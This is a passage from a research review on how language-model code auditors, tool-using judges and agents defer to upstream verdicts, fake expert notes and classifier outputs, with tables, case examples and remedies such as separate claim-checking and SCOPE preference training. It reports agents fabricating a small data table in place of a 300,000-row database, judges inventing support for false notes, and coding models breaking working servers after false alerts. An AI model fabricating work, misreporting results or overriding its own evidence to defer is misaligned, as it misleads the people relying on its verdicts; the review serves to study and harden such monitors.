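The remedy that held up uses two calls. In the first, the model checks the analyser's claims against the function, labels each one as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. In the second, it audits the function with the confirmed notes and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) and did not lower it when the notes were true. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141.

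For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not significant (p = 0.13). Its detection with true notes fell by 5 points, which was also not significant, though the checking call could plausibly have caused the drop. The auditor now relies on a new upstream verdict from the checking call, which can itself be wrong. For example, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of true concerns, which shows that a checker can reject good warnings as well as bad guarantees.

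The 12-point gain may also be larger than it would be in a working pipeline. Every false assurance in the test concerned an operation near a real flaw, so the list of contradicted claims pointed the auditor towards the right place. An ordinary analyser will also make mistakes about harmless operations, and listing those mistakes would point the auditor to the wrong places. Still, separate checking is the best-supported remedy of the eight, though it requires a second call for each function.

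### Prior marks of "safe" and "vulnerable"

Many pipelines pass on a bare verdict with nothing in it to check. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an automated security analysis had marked a function either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". They used 435 PrimeVul pairs and showed every function with each mark. Changing the mark from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" had these effects, in percentage points:

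| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA 3.3** | +41 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +28 | +32 |
| **Qwen3 Coder** | +28 | +24 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | +25 | +20 |
| **LLaMA 4** | +9 | +9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +4 | +5 |
| **GPT 5.2** | −9 | −11 |
| **Mistral 3** | −9 | −14 |

The two columns are close in every row. The mark led most models to flag more code and two to flag less, but it hardly changed how well any of them separated vulnerable functions from patched ones. Shahriar and colleagues found that across these tests and others that varied the code's supposed author or the wording of the task, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 extra points of false positives.

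They take this as a sign of bias, arguing that a closer look at harmless code should not produce more flags. That would be true of a reviewer that never misreads code. But the odds calculation at the start shows that a fallible reviewer should condemn more borderline functions, including some harmless ones, when a tool that is usually right flags them. Each function in this experiment received both marks, so the marks had no connection with the truth and could not have helped any reviewer tell the two versions apart. The results show that the marks changed verdicts, but a sensible reviewer that believed the marks would have produced much the same pattern.

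The models' explanations are a better sign of bias. In the test that varied the author, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable when the prompt attributed them to a senior security engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine, and in five it clearly described a different one, which looks like rationalization.

With bare marks, assurances did not consistently affect detection more than warnings did. Across five of the models, the "SAFE" mark changed detection by an average of 11 points compared with no mark, and the "VULNERABLE" mark by 8. With softer wording, that the code had passed or not passed security checks before merging, the figures were 4 and 8. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two LLM judges that all tests had passed had no significant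 effect. Liu and Gao's asymmetry may therefore depend on notes that name a particular check, because a bare mark gives a model nothing specific to look for.

### False alarms when the model can change the code

An auditor only gives a verdict, so investigating a false alarm wastes little more than time. A model that writes or edits code can break a working program by acting on one. Lunghi and colleagues ran an analyser while models wrote programs and showed the models each alert as it came up. Some tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, a setting that one of the analyser's rules flags. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. But in 79 of 83 cases where the program had worked without the alerts, the models removed the setting, which left the server unreachable.

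Checking the code would not have helped the auditors, because the flagged setting was there. The alert was false only because the task required that setting. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such alerts before the model sees them, since telling the model to ignore them was not enough.

Models can also damage work when simply told it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents by telling them that correct work, done by them or a teammate, was faulty. According to Farrag's summary, the agents damaged correct work in six kinds of task, including coding.

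## A judge with tools and a false pre-screening note

The code auditors could only read the function in front of them. A judge with tools can also run programs, open files and query databases to check a doubtful claim. Developers increasingly use such judges to grade the work of AI agents. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that judges without tools have to rely on the surface of the text. They found that tools raised the average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72.

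Those tests did not include an earlier verdict. Brown and colleagues gave judges the finished work, tools to inspect it, and a note that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. Even with the tools, the judges abandoned many correct verdicts.

### Four judges and five datasets

Each judge received the full record of an agent's work and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets:

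- Postgres: changing records in a database
- Filesystem: reorganising files
- Deep Search: answering research questions from the web
- Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported bugs in open-source software

The first three are parts of AJ-Bench. Brown and colleagues say automatic checks supplied all the correct answers, but Shi and colleagues say people labelled the Deep Search answers.

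The procedure was the same as in the Sonnet example at the start, with a note that always contradicted the judge's blind verdict. In the note, a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that the agent left requirements unmet, or that it met them all. The harmful flip rates were:

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
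| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |

The paper twice calls the first judge Opus 4.6, but this is probably a slip. It also reports that the judge rejected the temperature setting, and AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that behavior as a change introduced with version 4.7.

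The paper's headline figure, that one note overturns "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, roughly matches Opus's overall rate. Some individual results are higher, but they come from few items. For example, Qwen3's 77% is 36 of 47 verdicts.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist better when the work is easier to verify, as with SWE-bench's executable tests. They did not measure how verifiable each dataset was, and the table only partly supports the idea. Opus flipped at a similar rate on four of the five datasets, and GPT-OSS flipped more often on SWE-bench than on any other dataset except Postgres.

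Sonnet was the judge least swayed by the false note, but another copy of Sonnet had produced the work it judged in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, and models may favour their own output. On the three AJ-Bench datasets, where other models did the work, Sonnet's harmful flip rate was 21%, still only about half of Opus's 40%.

The notes also corrected some mistakes:

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes | Wrong verdicts corrected | Break-even point |
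|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 76.3% | 62.3% | 65% | 37% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 74.7% | 75.1% | 33% | 25% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 72.1% | 67.8% | 46% | 34% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 70.5% | 62.8% | 42% | 41% |

The break-even point is the share of disagreements in which the note must be right to raise the judge's accuracy, assuming the flip rates stay the same. Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with them, so an engineer who chose a judge by its accuracy without notes would have picked the one most easily misled.

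All four judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, which suggests that their own evidence partly protected them. Brown and colleagues did not run the same judges without tools, so the experiment shows that tools don't fully protect a judge, but it doesn't show how much they help.

The supposed writer of a much weaker note had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, this note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% may be noise, since there was no second set of blind runs to compare it with.

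### Two hundred migrated rows

In one Postgres task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required fields, and compared individual records with the source. It passed the work with a confidence of 0.99.

In another run, the judge received a stronger note than the one in the main experiment. This note stated that the expert had verified that the agent "DEFINITELY" did not succeed. The judge made the same checks and described the database evidence as clear. It then recounted the rows to reconcile them with the expert's claim, and again found all 200. Even so, it wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", listed the expert's claim as evidence, and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70.

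An expert's opinion usually deserves some weight, and the judge could not have known that this expert didn't exist. But the stated confidences imply an extreme amount of weight. A confidence of 0.99 that the work succeeded means odds of 99 to 1, and a confidence of 0.70 that it failed means odds of success of 3 to 7. The note would therefore have to multiply the odds of failure by:

*99 ÷ (3/7) = 231*

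To deserve that much trust, even an expert who caught every failure could wrongly mark no more than one in 231 successful runs as a failure. A model's stated confidence is a rough guide to its beliefs, but even allowing for that, only a note from an exceptionally reliable expert would deserve such trust.

### Do judges that investigate more resist better?

In runs with a false note, the two Claude judges flipped more often when they took more turns to investigate (correlation of +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet). The open-weight judges flipped less often when they took more turns (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3).

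Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the Claude judges to look harder can't fix the problem. The correlations between investigation length and flips don't establish this, because the judges chose how long to investigate. A complicated task may take more turns and leave more room for doubt. Conflict with the note may also prolong the investigation, as in the migration example, where the judge recounted the rows because of the expert's claim. In both cases, longer investigations would be associated with more flips without causing them. The figures also pool five datasets that may differ in both flip rate and typical length. The correlations are also weak: a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

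To test whether investigation causes flips, an experimenter would have to set the amount of investigation and compare results on the same items. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test that varied reasoning effort, in which simulated users pressed a wrong answer on models that had no tools. On the harder logic puzzles, with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong answer in 19.2% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%, while neither model adopted it in any conversation with maximum reasoning.

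The extra reasoning worked largely because it let the models solve the puzzles. Before any pressure, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of them with reasoning off and 98.1% with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, the eight models in the study gave in during 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve, but 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could. More reasoning may therefore help a judge that hasn't found the answer, but the judge in the migration example had found it and deferred anyway.

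### Wording, source and placement

Brown and colleagues next changed the note one feature at a time, using only Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A pass-or-fail verdict was too coarse to show small differences, so they gave the judge failed work and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which ones were present. The note attributed every type on the list to the work. They measured the note's effect as:

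*effect = extra error types marked with the note / error types left unmarked without it*

If the judge marks two of seven error types without a note and five with one, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. There was no answer key for the error types, so the effect measures how much the judge's marks changed with the note, not how often the judge was wrong.

When the note asserted that the errors were present, the effect was 46% to 65%, depending on the grammar of the sentence. When it asked the judge to check for them, the effect was 22% to 24%. Naming a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. The source of an assertion also mattered:

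| Supposed source | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Domain expert** | 80% |
| **Reviewer** | 69% |
| **None given** | 62% |
| **Automated checker** | 54% |
| **Earlier LLM judge** | 38% |

The wording for the LLM judge differed slightly from the others, which may account for some of the gap. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar order for judges without tools that were told who had written an answer. They favoured experts most, then other people, then language models, and they rarely mentioned the source in their reasons.

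More confident wording also had more effect. An automated checker's finding moved the judge by 62% with "definitely", 41% with "likely" and 22% with "possibly". The effect also depended on where the same note appeared. It was 77% in the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions, 66% in a user's message at the end, and 43% in a message in the assistant's own voice at the end of the agent's record. Repeating the note 25 times throughout the record did not increase the 43% effect.

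In most automated pipelines the note comes from a model, not an expert, so the harmful flip rates in the main experiment probably overstate the effect of an honestly labelled model verdict on these judges, although an effect of 38% is far from negligible. Engineers could reduce the influence by naming the model as the source, reporting its uncertainty and presenting its findings as points to check. Leaving out the source may be worse than naming a model, since the unattributed note had more effect. Keeping the note out of the system prompt should also help. But these results come from one judge on one task, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether these changes would also lose helpful corrections.

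Newer judges may resist some claims. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five LLM judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges compared two answers after reading that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. None met the threshold for bias, which required strong evidence that the claim changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change when the same prompt is repeated. But these judges had no tools, and a claim about popular opinion is easier to dismiss than an expert's review of the same work.

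### False failure notes did more harm

On four of the five datasets, the judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. The table gives the harmful flip rate for each kind of note, with the four judges combined:

| Dataset | False failure note | False success note |
|---|---|---|
| **Postgres** | 61% | 34% |
| **Filesystem** | 50% | 18% |
| **Deep Search** | 53% | 14% |
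| **Terminal-Bench** | 28% | 5% |
| **SWE-bench** | 21% | 36% |

In the code audits, false assurances did more damage than false alarms. A model could often refute a false alarm by finding a single check. The failure notes here named no defect, so a judge had to confirm every requirement to refute one, but needed to find only one defect to refute a success note. This may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

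Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the exception. Models may have seen SWE-bench's problems in training, and the agents' records often contain passing tests that the agents produced themselves. A judge may find it hard to dismiss a passing test, which would make a false failure note less convincing and a false success note more convincing.

There is good evidence that models have seen the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. But a judge that has memorized the right fix should resist both kinds of false note, so memorization alone doesn't explain why success notes did more harm.

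Mistakes in the answer key might distort the results. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of those 138. Some tests reject correct fixes. If a judge fails such a fix without a note and passes it after reading a note saying it succeeded, the experiment records a harmful flip even though the second verdict is right.

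### Three ways of reaching the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. In *over-trust*, the judge investigates about as well as it did without the note and reaches the same conclusion, but then reverses its verdict. The migration is one example. In another, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files as asked, called some of the new locations "debatable", and marked the requirement unmet.

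In *hallucination*, the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size. It then claimed that the real grader would look in a different folder, although the judge's own check had shown that it was in the folder under evaluation.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops checking early. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the records in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, the judge never looked at the real tables, called the made-up data a "minor concern", and gave it 95.

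A panel of three language models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the types by majority vote. Each model compared the runs with and without the note, knowing the correct answer. If all three disagreed, Opus's choice counted. The panel classified 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's as over-trust. The open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three types.

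To validate the panel, three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on whether the agent had completed its task. All three agreed on 76% of them, and the majority classified 73% of the flips as over-trust, 18% as stopping early and 9% as invented support. The panel matched the human majority on 74% of the flips. Opus alone matched it on 77%, slightly more than the full panel, and DeepSeek-R1 alone matched it on only 34%, about the same as random guessing.

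The panel tended to over-report invented support, finding it in 26 of the 97 flips, while the human majority found it in 9. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that judges invent support most often when deciding whether a task is complete and less often on more subjective questions, such as how robust the code is. The higher rate for task completion could come from the panel's errors, and there is no human check for the subjective questions.

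The evidence that over-trust is the most common type is stronger, since both the people and the panel found it. But the classification still depends on the judges' stated reasoning. The label also covers any case in which a judge reached the right conclusion and then let the expert's opinion override it, so it doesn't prove that the judge gave the expert too much weight.

### What the remedies cost

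Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18% | 30% |
| **Warn that any earlier verdict may be unreliable** | 5% | 12% |
| **Require an observed fact for each requirement** | 16% | 19% |
| **Add guidance drawn from the judge's past runs** | 8% | 13% |
| **Have a second pass overturn unsupported failures** | 16% | 29% |

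The starting rates differ from Sonnet's 11% and 33% in the main experiment, so the rows are best compared with each other.

The one-line warning prevented the most harmful flips but also lost 18 of every 30 helpful corrections. Requiring observed facts did little, perhaps because an over-trusting judge already has the facts and reads them differently. The second pass had no tools and reviewed only failing verdicts, so it could not catch flips from fail to pass. Both the warning and the added guidance targeted this kind of note, and the guidance gives "expert already reviewed this" as an example of something that isn't evidence. Either remedy might therefore work less well against a cue its writers had not anticipated.

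Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the note is right. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the note is right and the judge's blind verdict is wrong. The note then changes accuracy on those disagreements by:

*without a warning: 30p − 18(1 − p) percentage points*

*with the warning: 12p − 5(1 − p) percentage points*

The judge is equally accurate with and without the warning when *p* is about 42%. Above that, it does better without the warning. Below about 29%, the note lowers accuracy even with the warning, so hiding the note is best. The warning is the best of the three options only between those two values. To choose among them, an engineer would need to know how often the upstream component is right when it disagrees with the judge. This rate is usually lower than the component's overall accuracy.

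Some of the lost corrections may not have been worth much. Across the four judges, the panel attributed 29% of helpful corrections to deference that happened to be right, 38% to a new reading of evidence the judge already had, and 33% to better investigation. In one case of better investigation, the judge was checking an agent's claim that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked it. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it, and correctly failed the work. Brown and colleagues want a remedy that prevents unsupported deference but keeps corrections like this one. They did not classify the corrections that each remedy removed, so it is unclear how many of this kind were lost.

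## An agent that repeats a graph classifier's answer

Wang and Vemuri tested an agent that sorted research papers into 40 subjects. Unlike Brown and colleagues' judges, which received an unrequested note, this agent had to call its classifier to get a verdict. Engineers who build such agents often assume that the agents will weigh the result against other evidence.

The papers come from a network of about 169,000 papers linked by citations. The classifier, a graph neural network, labels each paper by combining its features with those of the papers linked to it. Wang and Vemuri trained it on papers with known subjects and then froze it, so it stayed the same however the agent used it.

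They compared four ways of classifying the same papers:

- the classifier alone
- an agent that could call the classifier
- an agent that could look up the known subjects of up to ten linked papers, or neighbours
- an agent with no tools

The three agents used the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (7B) in the main test, and all of them read the start of each paper's title and abstract. Wang and Vemuri ran the comparison five times, each time with a newly trained classifier and a new sample of 150 papers. They split the papers into three equal groups by how many of a paper's neighbours shared its subject. The share of papers classified correctly was:

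| Neighbours with the same subject | Classifier alone | Agent with classifier | Agent with neighbour lookup | Agent with no tools | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 30%** | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| **30% to 70%** | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| **70% or more** | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The measure of deference is *agreement*, the share of papers on which the agent with the classifier gave the same answer as the classifier alone. It was 97.6% in the first two groups and 99.2% in the third. With the classifier, the agent matched its own unaided answers at most 37% of the time, so most of this agreement came from following the tool rather than from shared judgment. Some of the mismatch with its unaided answers may be noise, because the model's answers varied between runs and nobody tested how often two unaided runs agreed.

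In 83% of queries, the agent made one call, read the label and answered. The label came with a confidence figure. A second call, which the agent had room to make, would have returned an anomaly score, defined in the tool's description as "higher means the GNN is more likely wrong on this node". Wang and Vemuri don't report how well the score predicted the classifier's errors, so it is unclear how much the agent missed.

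Copying the classifier was still much better than having no tools. Averaged over the three groups, the agent was right on 48% of papers with the classifier and 26% without it.

### The oracle gap

To estimate what deference costs, Wang and Vemuri imagined an oracle that looks at all three agents' answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one:

*oracle gap = share that at least one agent got right − share that the agent with the classifier got right*

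Of every 100 papers in the last row of the table, the agent with the classifier gets 71 right, the agent with the neighbour lookup gets 81, and at least one agent is right on 93. The gap between 71 and 93 is 22 papers. Always using the neighbour lookup would recover 10 of them. Recovering the other 12 would require knowing which papers the lookup gets wrong and another agent gets right.

According to Wang and Vemuri's list of tools, the agent with the classifier could not call the lookup, although they describe the lookup as an alternative the agent left unused. Part of the gap therefore comes from giving the agent one tool and not the other. Deference accounts for at least five of the 22 papers. The agent was right on 42 papers without tools, and its answers with and without the classifier matched on at most 37, so on at least five papers it was right without the classifier and wrong with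 it.

The oracle also knows the correct answers, which no real system does. Suppose two methods are each right on 70% of items and err independently. At least one of them is right on 91% (1 − 0.3²), for an oracle gap of 21 points. If nothing shows in advance which method is right on a given item, the best achievable accuracy is still 70%. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore distinguish between the oracle gap, the gain that a given set of signals allows, and the gain that a trained system achieves. When they tested systems that choose which language model should answer a question, the best one recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle gap.

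### Why a better model can have a larger gap

An agent that always copies its tool is exactly as accurate as the tool. If the underlying model improves, its other ways of answering get better, but the copied answers do not. The table shows agreement and the oracle gap in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model | Agreement with classifier | Gap: under 30% of neighbours share the subject | Gap: 30% to 70% | Gap: 70% or more |
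|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B** | 60% | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| **3B** | 97% | 9 | 18 | 12 |
| **7B** | 98% | 12 | 18 | 22 |

The gap in the last column rose from 12 points with the 3B model to 22 with the 7B model, and it rose in all five runs. The classifier was wrong on about 29 of every 100 of these papers. The other two agents got about 12 of those 29 right with the 3B model and about 22 with the 7B model. The larger model was better at working out a paper's subject from its neighbours, but the agent with the classifier gained nothing from this.

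The gap clearly grew only in the last of the three groups. It did not change in the middle group, and the increase in the first could be chance. The 1.5B model's large gap has a different cause. The model often disagreed with the classifier and was usually wrong when it did, which left it 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier.

### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri conclude that deference increases with capability, but their evidence is thin. They compared models from only one family, none larger than 7B parameters. The smallest, at 0.5B, rarely made a valid tool call. The trend consists of one jump in agreement between 1.5B and 3B, after which agreement stayed flat.

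That step may only show that the 3B model was better at using what it was given. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) gave models from three families reasoning that contained an altered step. Larger models followed the altered step more often, and the rate was halfway to its ceiling at about 1.7 billion parameters. A 1.5B model may disagree with a classifier because it handles supplied text badly, so its disagreement is not necessarily evidence of scepticism.

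The prompt also told the agent to call tools for evidence before answering. Wang and Vemuri acknowledge that this encouraged the calls, and say they measured only what the agent did with the result. But telling an agent to gather evidence from a tool may also imply that it should give the tool's answer some weight.

How often the agent agreed with the classifier depended heavily on the model family. With an English version of the original Chinese prompt, Qwen 7B still agreed 98% of the time, compared with 60% for OLMo-2-7B and 53% for Mistral-7B. OLMo and Mistral were right on 36% and 32% of papers, while the classifier was right on 49%. Qwen was therefore the most accurate of the three because it almost always copied the classifier's answer.

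In tests on other tasks, larger and newer models did not consistently adopt outside answers less often. Kawada and Kellis found that more capable models did so less often on arithmetic word problems. But on logic problems, all 12 of their models, from 3B to 70B, adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B adopted every one of these solutions when asked to solve the problem, even though it rejected them all when asked only to check them. Similarly, in the money-laundering monitor, Llama 70B followed the score far less than Llama 8B on readable cases but just as completely on unreadable ones.

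Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found the opposite of Wang and Vemuri's trend. They showed models from 2024 the track records of a human expert and an algorithm and asked them to bet on one. Smaller models were more likely to bet on the algorithm when it was the worse of the two. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models and found that larger ones also generally adopted corrupted tool results less often, though not with every tool.

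Training a model to reason at length doesn't reliably help either. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that reasoning models noticed tool faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. None of these tests used a graph classifier, but together they suggest that deference depends on the model and the task, and that size alone predicts it poorly.

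### A gate that decides when to trust the classifier

If an agent doesn't judge when to trust its tool, separate software might do it. Wang and Vemuri built a gate that used the neighbour lookup's answer when a paper's neighbours were similar enough in subject, and the classifier's answer otherwise. Where most neighbours shared the paper's subject, this raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, recovering about half the gap. But accuracy fell from 44% to 41% in the middle group and from 29% to 18% in the group with the fewest such neighbours, so the average fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%.

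The gate fails because it can measure whether the neighbours agree with each other but not whether they agree with the paper, which is what it has to find out. A statistics paper linked only to biology papers has neighbours that all agree, so the gate would use the lookup and probably answer "biology".

Wang and Vemuri then trained a gate on four features: how uniform the neighbours' subjects were, how much they disagreed, how many links the paper had, and the classifier's confidence. It reached 49.6%. To estimate how much these features could offer any gate, they took each paper and found the 31 most similar papers from the other four runs. They then used whichever method had worked best on those 31. This reached 53.7%, while the oracle reached 65.6%, so the share of the gap recovered was:

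*(53.7 − 48.1) / (65.6 − 48.1) = 5.6 / 17.5 = 32%*

A cruder version, which sorted papers into bins, recovered about 15% of the gap. This is the basis for the estimate that standard signs of uncertainty can recover a sixth to a third of it.

An agent with better judgment could not recover the rest from the same features. Suppose two papers have identical values on all four features, but the classifier is right about one paper and the lookup is right about the other. Any rule based only on these features must treat the two papers alike, so it will get one wrong.

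The estimate is not a strict limit, though. Shihab and colleagues point out that a failed gate doesn't prove the information is absent, because another method might extract more. The four features also leave out the paper's abstract and the anomaly score.

Software that chooses which language model should answer a question also seems to lack information it needs. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods of predicting which model would answer correctly. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of an oracle that always picks the best model, depending on the benchmark. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning added an average of only 1.24 points. On the one benchmark where they checked the effect of luck, it explained little of the gap, about 93% of which remained when they judged each model by the majority of ten answers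 instead of one. They suggest also showing the software part of each model's answer, which would give it evidence that isn't in the question.

Models can judge poorly even when they have complete information. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven recent models on 324 scenarios that included each partner's reliability and the cost of checking. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, but the other six models did so in only 56.5% to 81.5%. A strong model can therefore make good decisions about when to rely on an imperfect source if it is given the source's error rates, but pipelines seldom put these in the prompt.

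Even a perfect warning that a tool is wrong helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that rejecting bad search results improved an agent's answers only when the agent's own knowledge was reliable. In the citation network's first group, the classifier was wrong on 70% of papers, but the agent without tools was wrong on 84%.

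### The same test on Wikipedia articles

Wang and Vemuri repeated the experiment on WikiCS, a network of about 11,700 Wikipedia articles on computer science, sorted into ten categories. The 7B agent again copied the classifier, agreeing with it on 96% to 100% of articles.

The oracle gap was positive in every group, but this is weak evidence by itself because the gap can't be negative. It was 23 points where few neighbours shared the article's category, 10 in the middle group, and 3 where most did, the reverse of the pattern in the citation network. In the last group, the agent with the classifier was right on 96% of articles and the agent with the lookup on 85%. Switching to the lookup where most neighbours shared a category had helped on research papers, but here it would have lowered accuracy. The same four features recovered only about 12% to 14% of the overall gap.

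## Training models to weigh a verdict instead of copying it

Warning a reviewer about upstream verdicts makes it miss helpful corrections, and Wang and Vemuri's gates didn't have enough information to choose well between a classifier and a lookup. Another option is to train the reviewer itself. However, a model that is shown wrong labels and rewarded for resisting them can earn the reward without learning to judge whether a label is right.

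Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80% of them when it sees no label. Three crude policies would give these accuracies:

| Policy | No label | Wrong label | Correct label | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy the label** | 80% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| **Ignore the label** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Contradict the label** | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

If every label in training is wrong, a model earns the highest reward by contradicting labels. Adding correct labels removes that advantage, but a model that ignores labels still scores 80% whether they are right or wrong. A reviewer that weighs labels should beat 80% when the label is correct and fall only slightly below it when the label is wrong. To test this, an engineer needs matched versions of each item with the label correct, wrong and absent. Another version with an irrelevant note instead of a label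 lets the engineer check whether the reviewer is reacting to the label or to any extra text.

### Four versions of the same question

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built both a test and a training method on this design. The test has 1,000 questions in four versions each. One asks which pack is cheapest per unit: 8 for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The unit prices are $1.75, $2.00 and $1.50, so the answer is the 24-pack. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered as follows:

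| Version | Added text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | None | 24-pack | 24-pack |
| **Wrong** | A solutions PDF marks the 3-pack | 3-pack | 24-pack |
| **Correct** | A solutions PDF marks the 24-pack | 24-pack | 24-pack |
| **Irrelevant** | The handout is a draft without this entry | 24-pack | 24-pack |

The training method, SCOPE, uses separate questions on which wrong text misleads the model. For each question, it keeps two complete responses. The rejected response, *r⁻*, is the model's own answer after it followed the wrong text. The preferred response, *r⁺*, reaches the correct answer and usually comes from the clean version of the prompt. If the model gave no usable response to that version, the team gave it a private hint and left the hint out of the training prompt. For a question like the one about packs, *r⁺* would work out the unit prices and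 *r⁻* would choose the 3-pack. The model trains on the same pair under all four versions of the prompt.

SCOPE uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. For a prompt *z*:

*Δ(z) = β × [log(π(r⁺|z) / π₀(r⁺|z)) − log(π(r⁻|z) / π₀(r⁻|z))]*

*loss(z) = −log σ(Δ(z))*

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and *π₀* is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant *β* is 0.1, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree, so *Δ* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from *r⁻* to *r⁺*. SCOPE gives the four versions equal weight:

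*total loss = ¼ × (wrong + clean + correct + irrelevant)*

Sun and colleagues compared this with a prompt warning, with *supervised fine-tuning* (imitating the preferred responses without seeing the rejected ones), and with DPO on the wrong versions alone:

| Model and method | Clean | Wrong text | Correct text | Irrelevant text | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, untrained** | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
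| **Warning** | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| **Supervised** | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| **DPO, wrong text only** | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| **SCOPE** | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B, untrained** | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| **Warning** | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| **Supervised** | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
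| **DPO, wrong text only** | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| **SCOPE** | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

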